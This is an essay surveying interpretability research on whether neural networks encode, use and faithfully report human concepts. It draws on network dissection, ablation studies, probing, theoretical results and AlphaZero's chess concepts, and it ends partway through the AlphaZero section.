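# Human concepts inside neural networks, and how reliably they can be exposed as extra outputs

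## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept and to output it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Such networks classify photographs, play chess and produce text. To turn an input into an answer, a network computes many intermediate numbers, and nobody assigns these a meaning in advance. Interpretability researchers search them for patterns that match concepts people already have words for, such as a wheel in a photograph, a king in check, or a false sentence. Where such a pattern exists, a developer can try to add an extra output to the network, so that it gives a named concept ("wheel: present") alongside its answer ("ambulance"). *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of this work, gives the usual motives.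 A user in law or medicine could learn what information an answer is based on, and a developer could debug a network by altering its concepts.

Whether anyone should believe the extra output is a harder matter, partly because the verb "represent" covers several different claims.

### Layers, activations and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. For a given input, each layer therefore produces a list of numbers, called its activation. In convolutional networks, long the standard for images, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a coarse map with one number for each position.

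Training sets the network's weights. In the simplest case, developers collect inputs with the right answers, run the network on the inputs, and measure its error. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. The error depends only on the network's final answer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "hangar". The training labels identified only the scenes, not the objects in them.

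Researchers can split a trained network in two at a layer of their choice, and results often differ from layer to layer. The backbone *f* is everything up to and including that layer, and it turns an input *x* into the activation *a* = *f*(*x*). The task head *g* is the rest of the network, and it turns the activation into the answer, so the whole network computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). A concept reader π takes an activation and gives a concept score, π(*a*). These letters vary between papers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses *f* for the whole network and *g* for the added reader, while *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) uses *g* for the part before the split and *f* for the part after it.

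### Human concepts and two conditions for representing them

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by describing two roles that concepts play. In their abstractional role, concepts divide things into those they apply to and those they do not. For example, "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London, and a person who has the concept can judge fairly competently whether it applies to a new case. In their functional role, concepts make it possible to perform tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before. This learning is a matter of degree, since she may still fail when a sum includes a negative number.

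On this account, a concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Even a term known only to a few dozen radiologists qualifies. The set of human concepts changes over time, and "smartphone" would not have been one a hundred years ago. A pattern in pixels that nobody can recognise or talk about is not a human concept, even if a network can use it to predict the right answer.

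Freiesleben says that part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions, coactivation and functional role. Coactivation means that the part responds when the model receives instances of the concept. Functional role means that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The part can be a single unit, a parameter or a combination of many. "Represent" here has the same sense as when we say that Newton's law of gravity represents mass by the variable *m*, because increasing *m* increases the predicted pull. This sense of the word doesn't imply that the model has thoughts or experience.

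To test for coactivation in the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues compared the image regions where each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer was most active with object outlines that a separate program had drawn. Unit 150 matched airplanes best. The match was loose, with an intersection over union (the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together) of 9.0%. But the researchers also tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled object pictures not used in training. There, a threshold on the unit's activity distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

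A unit's functional role can be tested by forcing it to output zero while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one experiment, silencing four units that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Silencing the 20 units most important to ski resorts cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

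Freiesleben examined earlier work from the same line of research and was not persuaded that single units represent concepts. The researchers had counted overlaps as low as 4% as a match, and removing units reduced class performance by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. The ski-resort figures are much stronger, at least for small groups of units.

A fall in accuracy shows that the silenced units matter for recognising ski resorts, but it is weaker evidence that they matter *as* detectors of snow or trees. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a street map of Toronto, which can guide a walker and also soak up spilled milk. Taking the map away hinders both activities, but only the walking depends on what the map shows. Yetman therefore requires more than information and a causal role. The system's behaviour must also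 be able to vary with the internal state in a way that fits its content. For a snow unit, this could mean that turning it down lowers the score for "ski resort" without changing the score for "beach". Removing the units barely affected the other scene classes, which is at least evidence against general damage.

### Encoded, used, faithfully reported

Disciplines differ in what they require before calling something a "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts the usages into three levels. At the loosest level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that some later stage could use. At the strictest, the state must play a causal role in the system. The paper does not rank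 the levels, which is sensible because an engineer who wants to reuse a network for a new task needs only the right information in a usable format. But much of the disagreement over whether networks "represent" things is about which level people have in mind. For concept outputs, it is better to avoid the word "represent" and make three separate claims.

A network **encodes** a concept *c* if a reader π can recover from the activation *a* whether *c* is present, on inputs not used to fit π. The mutual information *I*(*c*; *a*) = *H*(*c*) − *H*(*c* | *a*), where *H* stands for uncertainty, is above zero whenever knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. This condition alone is far too easy to satisfy, because processing an input cannot add information about it, so whatever information a late layer carries about airplanes was already in the pixels. Baker and colleagues point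 out that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. A later layer can make the concept available to a simple reader, typically a weighted sum with a threshold. Whether a concept is encoded therefore always depends on the class of readers considered, and a finding that doesn't state the class has little content.

**The network uses the concept.** This means that changing the concept in *a* changes the answer *g*(*a*) in the way the concept's meaning predicts. Belinkov explains that a successful reader cannot establish this, because the researcher fits π to the activations of a finished network without using the network's own task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats, for language models, that being able to decode a feature does not imply that the model relies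 on it.

**The added output reports the concept faithfully.** The score π(*a*) reflects the concept as the network uses it in its own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argue that human labels cannot measure faithfulness, because these labels record what the model should have done. Suppose a scene classifier mistakes a silver pipeline for an airplane and therefore answers "hangar". A faithful concept output would be "airplane", although an accurate one, which agrees with the true labels, would be "no airplane". Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable and prefer to measure it by degree.

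A network can represent a concept that its output usually doesn't reflect. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested it on pictures that combined one of 16 shapes with one of 16 textures, such as a knife covered in elephant skin. Its label matched the texture for 32.1% of the pictures and the shape for 19.3%. Next, they froze the network and fitted linear classifiers to its activations. From the convolutional layers, these classifiers recovered the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%.

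So shape was easier to read from AlexNet than texture, but the network's answers more often followed texture. AlexNet encodes shape but makes rather little use of it. Its answer matched the shape in 37.5% of the cases where it matched either shape or texture. This evidence about use is indirect, because the experiment varied the pictures and not the activations. Hermann and colleagues also found that shape became harder to read in the layers just before the answer, which suggests that the network discards part of it there. If the shape reader were installed as an extra output, it could display "shape: knife" beside the answer "elephant". This would correctly describe the picture but tell a user almost nothing about why the network answered "elephant".

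An added output can give the wrong name to a concept the network uses. Suppose a developer wants to add an "elephant shape" output to AlexNet and fits it on ordinary photographs, in which nearly everything with an elephant's outline also has an elephant's skin. The output may well end up detecting the skin, a property AlexNet does use. It would then score well on other ordinary photographs but report an elephant shape for the elephant-skinned knife. There is some evidence that unfaithful reports are common in practice. Kumar and Ahuja measured how well the concepts and importance scores in an explanation reproduce a vision model's outputs, and found that many visually compelling explanations were not faithful.

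A network can output a concept through a component added after training, usually a probe, or through a head trained alongside the task head. It can also predict the concepts first and compute its answer only from those predictions, as in a concept bottleneck model.

### Who decides that it is an airplane

All of this assumes that someone can say which concept a pattern stands for. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) uses the scene classifier to argue that the statement "the network has learned *airplane*" already contains a human interpretation. He relies on an old distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts. Part of what *cat* means, for example, is that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Methods for finding concepts work from examples,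 which are only part of the extension, and a set of examples never fixes a single meaning.

The label "airplane" for unit 150 was the best match among 1,825 candidates that the outlining program could recognise. If the unit responds to something outside that list, the procedure will still return the nearest entry on it. People can inspect the image regions themselves instead of relying on a fixed list, but one region can fit many descriptions. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same problem about translating an unknown language and called it indeterminacy of reference.

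Even if the objection is right, unit 150 responds to photographs of airplanes, and the threshold on it works. It remains unclear which description of the unit would still fit pictures on which the candidate descriptions differ. A picture of a silver railway carriage would test this better than another thousand pictures of airliners. Räz thinks the problem can be reduced but not removed. He proposes checking whether methods with different weaknesses find the same concept, and building artificial datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes.

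## Why would a network trained only on a task form the concepts people use?

The labels that trained the scene classifier never mentioned airplanes, and yet one of its units came to respond to them. The usual explanation starts from the task. Hangars often contain airplanes, so a network that detects airplanes will make fewer mistakes about hangars, and gradient descent favours whatever reduces mistakes. In general form, the argument has four steps:

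1. The right answers to a task depend on certain properties of the world.
2. A network that predicts the answers well must track those properties.
3. People's concepts name many of the same properties.
4. So a network that predicts well will form many of the concepts people use.

Step 1 holds for most tasks people care about, but not for every training set. Freiesleben notes that networks can fit even random noise perfectly, so "predicts well" has to mean predicting well on new inputs. The word "must" in step 2 is doubtful, because a network may predict well from something other than the property that determines the right answer. Step 3 is an empirical claim about how closely human vocabulary matches the properties useful for prediction.

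Freiesleben finds a cruder version of the argument in much of the machine-learning literature. In this version, people rely on concepts to classify pictures or write text, so networks that do the same tasks must have developed the same concepts. That follows only if there is a single way to do each task.

### Features that work on a second task

Developers often build an image classifier by taking a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and adjusting it to the new task. This works well even with few new examples, which would be unlikely if the network had learned only the quirks of its original pictures. Freiesleben concludes that the features in such networks capture robust patterns.

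He distinguishes four kinds of feature that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. The first is the object's shape, which defines the class. The second is likely cues that people also use, such as pleats and laces, and the third is likely cues that people don't use, such as a typical sweater texture. The fourth is colours or backgrounds that happen to go with sweaters in only one dataset. Successful transfer is evidence that a network doesn't rely wholly on such accidents. But sweater texture is just as typical of sweaters in the next dataset, so a network could transfer well without any feature that people would recognise. Transfer therefore supports step 2 much more than step 3.

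### Theorems about recovering hidden factors

Step 2 also has a mathematical defence. Suppose that a few hidden factors, such as an object's size and position, generate every input. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, a network that classifies the inputs as well as possible must contain those factors.

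In their model of the data, each class *c* has a vector *v*<sub>c</sub> of length 1 in *d* dimensions. An example of the class starts as a list of *d* factors, *z*, which is a point on the unit sphere. The probability of *z* is proportional to exp(κ⟨*v*<sub>c</sub>, *z*⟩), where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and κ sets how tightly examples cluster around their class vector. A fixed one-to-one function turns *z* into the input *x*. The network consists of a backbone *f* and a linear layer with one weight vector *w*<sub>c</sub> for each class. Training has reached the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers.

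The core of the reasoning is short. At the lowest error, the network's class probabilities equal the true ones. For any two equally common classes *c* and *c*′, the logarithms of the probability ratios must then agree:

β⟨*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>c′</sub>, *f*(*x*)⟩ = κ⟨*v*<sub>c</sub> − *v*<sub>c′</sub>, *z*⟩

Here β is a scale the network learns. The right-hand side is linear in *z*, so with enough classes, pointing in enough directions, these equations together force *f*(*x*) to be a linear function of *z*. The simplest concept readers, which compute a weighted sum of the activation, can then recover any of the factors.

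The theorem's conditions are demanding. Every factor must affect the class probabilities and be visible in the input, so the theorem doesn't cover an object hidden behind another. It also doesn't determine which directions should be named, because two blends of size and height fit the equations just as well as "size" and "height" do.

Reizinger and colleagues used simulations to test how much the conditions matter. With five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors when the examples clustered very tightly around their class vectors. The researchers also trained a network on Shapes 3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, to name only the category of the object. A linear reader of its activations gave object sizes that correlated 0.99 with the true ones, compared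 with 0.21 for a reader of the raw pixels. For ordinary photographs, they used factors marked by human annotators, which they say are probably not the ones that generated the pictures. Linear readers recovered most of these factors better than chance, though a few, such as "darker" and "brighter", could be recovered just as well from an untrained network or the raw input.

Language models learn a different task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derived a related result for them. They assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts **c** generates both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, and that the concepts account for every connection between the two. The model's final activation is then approximately

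*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** · [log *p*(**c** = **c**<sub>i</sub> | *x*)]<sub>i</sub> + **b**

where *i* runs over every possible combination of concept values, and **A** and **b** are constants. In words, the activation is a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader of the text would assign to the combinations.

This result also depends on several assumptions. The model must predict the true probabilities of the next token, which takes sufficient data, a large enough network and successful training. The tokens' output weights must differ in enough independent directions. The text and next token together must almost determine which concepts are present, but replacing one token with another must change the concepts' probabilities only slightly. Even then, **A** may lose some concepts because it compresses heavily: twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations,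 while an activation has some thousands of numbers. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate result about pairs of texts that differ in a single concept.

They tested that result on 27 such concepts in the Llama 2 and Pythia families of language models. For each concept, they took the difference between the model's activations on contrasting examples and also trained a linear classifier to tell the examples apart. As the theory predicts, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and hardly at all with the differences for the other 26. But this is a mild test, because the differences and the classifiers came from the same examples, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

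Both theorems assume that hidden factors generate the data, and Liu and colleagues also assume that these factors are concepts people can interpret. Step 3 is therefore one of the premises. If the factors behind a text are the ones people have words for, a good next-token predictor will encode named concepts. Whether people have words for those factors depends on the world and on human language, so it can't be proved by a theorem about training.

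### Agents that can pursue many goals

A theorem about systems that act makes weaker assumptions about the learner. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They prove that anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out these probabilities, provided the agent is good enough at goals with many steps.

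The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a door. We give it the goal that, out of 100 pushes, *either* at most *k* succeed *or* more than *k* succeed, and it has to indicate its choice by its first action. A competent robot picks the likelier alternative. When *k* is 5 it will choose "more than *k*", and when *k* is 95 it will choose "at most *k*". If it switches at around 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action yields the full table of probabilities. Its error is at most

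√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with a probability of 50% and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001.

The original proof covers agents that see the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state or act at random, although those that act at random must have a failure rate below one half. Richens and colleagues found that their method worked in a small simulated environment even when agents failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

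This is a strong version of "must", but it applies to fewer systems than the title suggests. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. An image classifier, which receives one picture and gives one answer, is closer to that case. Even for a capable agent, the theorem covers only transitions between states that the researcher has listed in advance. A chess program that can pursue many different goals must somehow encode which positions can follow which moves, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the program groups together all the positions with a king in check. And since the method recovers the model from the agent's behaviour, it doesn't show where in the activations to look. Richens and colleagues add that they proved the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

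### Do different networks end up with the same representation?

Step 2 would be more plausible if only a few internal representations allowed a network to perform well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is increasingly the case. Each additional task rules out some representations, so the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations suit them all. As networks become larger and more general, they should therefore converge on a single representation, which Huh and colleagues take to be a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

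To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues fed both the same items and found each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network's activation space. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard collection resembled one another more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models Wikipedia pictures and the language models the pictures' captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours for each caption matched the vision models' neighbours for the corresponding picture.

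Several replies appeared in 2026, most of them about what the networks share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with network size alone. Wider layers score as more similar by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions to measure the score expected by chance, then corrected for it. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and one popular measure, which uses the similarities between all items at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall layout or even the distances between neighbours.

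That conclusion is in dispute. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison confuses the scale of the structure with whether exact distances count. They linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible tree and checked which links the trees shared. This overlap is a large-scale property that ignores distances, and it too generally rose with capability after the correction. Agreement on distances was much weaker at both scales. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove the large-scale trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

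What the networks agree on matters more for the argument from task demands. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the apparent alignment reflects spurious correlations. For example, two networks that both sort pictures by texture will place many of the same pictures close together, even if neither has a concept of shape. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises Huh and colleagues for assuming, in their mathematical argument, that every sensor records events without losing information. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that touch can convey shapes but not colours. I expect networks trained on different senses to agree only on what both senses pick up.

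### A shortcut that works 95% of the time

Suppose a network is trained to label 100 pictures, half of cats and half of elephants, and the correct label is always the animal's shape. In 95 pictures the texture matches the shape, and in the other five the animal has the other species' skin. A network that responds only to texture scores 95% without any concept of shape.

Training puts only weak pressure on the network to learn more than texture. The answer is uncertain by one bit before the network sees a picture, and texture alone removes about 0.71 bits. Shape could remove the remaining 0.29, but so could memorising the five odd pictures or exploiting some background that happens to set them apart. A perfect training score would therefore not prove that the network had learned shape. Testing it on new pictures with the same mixture wouldn't help much either, since a texture-only network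 would again get about 95% right. If texture and shape disagreed in half of the test pictures, the texture-only network's score would drop to 50%.

Researchers call such a substitute a shortcut. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Shortcuts contradict the "must" in step 2, at least for any level of performance that a shortcut can reach. But a network that relies on a shortcut can still encode the concept it neglects. AlexNet, for instance, encoded shape but made little use of it. Shortcuts may thus weaken the claim that a network *uses* a concept more than the claim that it encodes it.

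### Useful features that people do not use

A network could track the right sort of property and still not share our concepts. Adding noise that people can't see to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it "gibbon". Freiesleben reports that Ilyas and colleagues (2019) interpret such errors as evidence that classifiers also learn features that people don't use but that reliably predict the class, even in new pictures. If they are right, step 2 holds but step 3 fails. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this kind probably outnumber the ones people have. Nobody has counted them, but there is no known reason why people should have words for every predictive feature of an image.

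The philosopher Florian Boge makes a related objection, which Freiesleben also summarises. He argues that networks learn "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. A proxy takes over the role of a concept in certain inferences without capturing the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. For instance, an internal state might stand in for *cat* when the network sorts pets but have no connection to *animal*. A proxy is enough for a developer who wants an output that reads "cat" for pictures of cats, as long as new pictures stay within the contexts where it works, but not for a user who expects "cat" to imply "animal".

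### Many networks for the same data

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the examples perfectly. Even the best possible predictor is defined only by its answers to inputs that can occur, so its definition doesn't directly constrain the intermediate steps.

A network can produce the right output without being neatly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, shows this with small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. The outputs were practically the same, but the bred networks tended to handle a meaningful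 aspect of the picture in one place, while the trained ones split it into pieces and mixed these with unrelated aspects. The paper calls the second pattern a fractured entangled representation and hypothesises that larger networks may have it too. However, a network that draws one skull benefits far less from reusable parts than one that must deal with millions of pictures, so the result may not carry over.

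In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise much of the field for taking for granted that a complex task can be solved only with human concepts, and then looking for the units that represent them. They list several differences between networks and people that count against this assumption. Dropout, a common training technique, penalises reliance on individual units. People face a wide variety of tasks, and they share concepts partly because they have to communicate, whereas training a classifier doesn't require it to communicate.

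The argument about dropout counts against single units encoding concepts, but a combination of many units could still encode one. I think the argument about communication is the best of the three for image classifiers. It is much weaker for language models, because their training data consist of people communicating. Training a model to predict the word "wheel" in the right places at least pushes it to match how people use the word.

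### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument from task demands is strongest when no simpler cue can replace the concept. In chess, for example, whether the king is in check affects which moves are legal in every position, and a program that relied on a cue that agrees with check 95% of the time would keep proposing illegal moves. The argument is weaker for wheels in a network that has to recognise ambulances, because the network can also use the colour, the lettering or the lights.

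A network that serves many tasks, or an agent that pursues long and varied goals, is also more likely to form a human concept, because it has fewer substitutes for the concept than a classifier with one narrow job. It also helps if the features that usually accompany a concept are sometimes missing from the training data, as when more than 5% of pictures show elephants with the wrong skin. Training only pushes a network to form a concept if the concept can be detected in the input and affects the answer.

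The origin of the data matters for step 3. Text and the rules of games already contain distinctions that people drew, so a network that predicts them well must represent those distinctions to some degree. Photographs contain far fewer, because many human concepts depend on purposes and conventions that a camera doesn't record. A scene classifier, for example, rarely needs to distinguish a wrapped gift from an identical box in a shop window.

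## Which human concepts have been found inside trained networks?

Photographs may contain fewer distinctions that people have already drawn than text or the rules of a game do, which would make image classifiers a hard test of whether networks form human concepts. Network dissection is the best-known method for finding such concepts in image classifiers. Bau's group later refined it and found the airplane unit in the scene classifier.

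### Matching units to labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether a single unit is active in the parts of a picture where people see a particular thing. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect pictures in which the concepts are already labelled. The researchers merged several collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels.
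2. Run every picture through the finished network and record the map of activity that each convolutional unit produces.
3. For each unit *k*, find the level that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all pictures.
4. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture and mark the positions above that level. This gives a region *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) for each picture *x*.
5. Compare this region with the region *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) labelled with concept *c*, adding up over the pictures:

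   IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ |*M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) ∩ *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)| / Σ |*M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) ∪ *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)|

6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 looks very low, partly because the small size of a unit's region limits its score. A unit that marks 0.5% of positions can cover at most a quarter of a concept that fills 2% of them, so it would score only 0.25 even if every position it marked lay on the concept. Random marks would score about 0.004. But when the unit's region and the concept's region are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the unit's region lies on the concept. Such a unit does much better than chance, but calling it a "wheel detector" would overstate how selective it is.

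Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer had a human-written description that raters judged valid. For these units, raters accepted the automatic label in 71% of cases and the human-written one in 91%. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) broke the results down by type of concept. Colours accounted for 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer, and objects for 114 of the 194 in the last. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for textures.

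Most concepts on the lists matched no unit. Freiesleben points out that even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units scored above 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. In 2020, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with a longer list of 1,825 concepts. The units matched about 5% of the list: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The highest score among the units shown on the project's website is 0.293.

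Which concepts appear in a network depends on its training task, which broadly fits the argument from task demands. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more object detectors than those trained to recognise single objects, presumably because a scene consists of many objects. Networks that learned from unlabelled pictures, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network was trained to add colour to grey pictures, so its inputs contained no colour, and almost none of its units detected colours.

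Networks can also learn human concepts without labels. Bau and colleagues (2020) examined a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens from unlabelled examples. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. In a similar network that generated churches, switching off 20 units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on units that matched doors could add a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky.

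### Removing the units

Matching regions establishes only coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's two conditions. To test the second condition, functional role, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time and measured accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

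In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to wheels most impaired recognition of classes in which wheels are an important part. Removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. This fits the suspicion that a network can recognise an ambulance partly by its lettering.

Freiesleben cites the average loss of only about 8% and also notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". Freiesleben expects that removing all of these units would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

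However, the figure of 8% greatly understates the effect of removing several units together. When Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference. In VGG-16, the ski-resort result was typical of the other scene classes. Without the 20 units most important to a class, the network could tell that class from the others with only 53.0% accuracy on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by just 3.6 points.

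The network's output for a given class therefore depends mostly on a small group of units. But the researchers chose these groups by their effect on the class, not by a shared label such as "airplane", so the experiments don't directly test Freiesleben's prediction.

### One unit or many?

The best evidence that single units match human concepts comes from a rotation test. *Network Dissection* replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did, whereas they would have matched as many if human concepts were equally easy to find in every direction of activation space. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network was about as accurate at its task with the mixtures (51.7%) as with the original units (51.9%).

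So the units a network learns are special in some way. But the rotation test compares single units only with random mixtures of units, which are a weak baseline. It doesn't compare them with a mixture chosen to suit a particular concept, which is what someone looking for airplanes would use.

Most of the other evidence suggests that concepts are spread over several units. Many units often match the same concept, and a single unit can match several concepts. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. The second unit closely resembles Räz's shiny tube example.

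The match between units and concepts also depends on details of training that barely affect accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts that AlexNet's units matched, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without. A network trained without dropout had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, even though dropout might be expected to spread concepts across units.

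Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed training to encourage or discourage units that respond mainly to one class. Discouraging such units could improve performance, while encouraging them made it worse. This counts against the idea that good performance requires specialised units, though a unit that favours one class is not the same as a unit for a concept like "wheel".

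Single-unit matches seem to be even rarer in a network that works with tables of data. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) studied one such network, TabPFN, on records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as heart failure, and the network's tasks included predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had an association with a specific diagnosis that was both significantly strong and significantly selective. The test was strict because it corrected for the very large number of neuron-diagnosis pairs. It also examined one neuron at a time, so it can't rule out that combinations of neurons encode many more diagnoses.

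These results show that "one unit per concept" is a poor general description. In some image classifiers, individual units partly match human concepts, but even there a concept usually involves several units. A developer doesn't need a dedicated unit to get a concept output, because a reader can combine as many units as necessary.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. So any human concepts inside it can't have come from human-made data or labels, apart from the rules of chess. It plays at a superhuman level when its network guides a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines the network without the search.

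"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. One of the simplest is whether the player has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure. A computer can calculate all of these exactly, so the study didn't depend on people labelling positions.

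McGrath and colleagues looked for the concepts with probes, small models trained to predict a concept from the activations of a frozen network. Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers for a position, and each probe used a weighted sum of one layer's numbers, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at or near zero. They fitted probes for every concept and layer at many stages of a training run of one million steps, using positions from 100,000 human games. As controls, they also fitted probes that took the raw description of the board as input and probes that predicted random numbers instead of the concept.

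Many human concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing fastest. A second training run developed very similarly.

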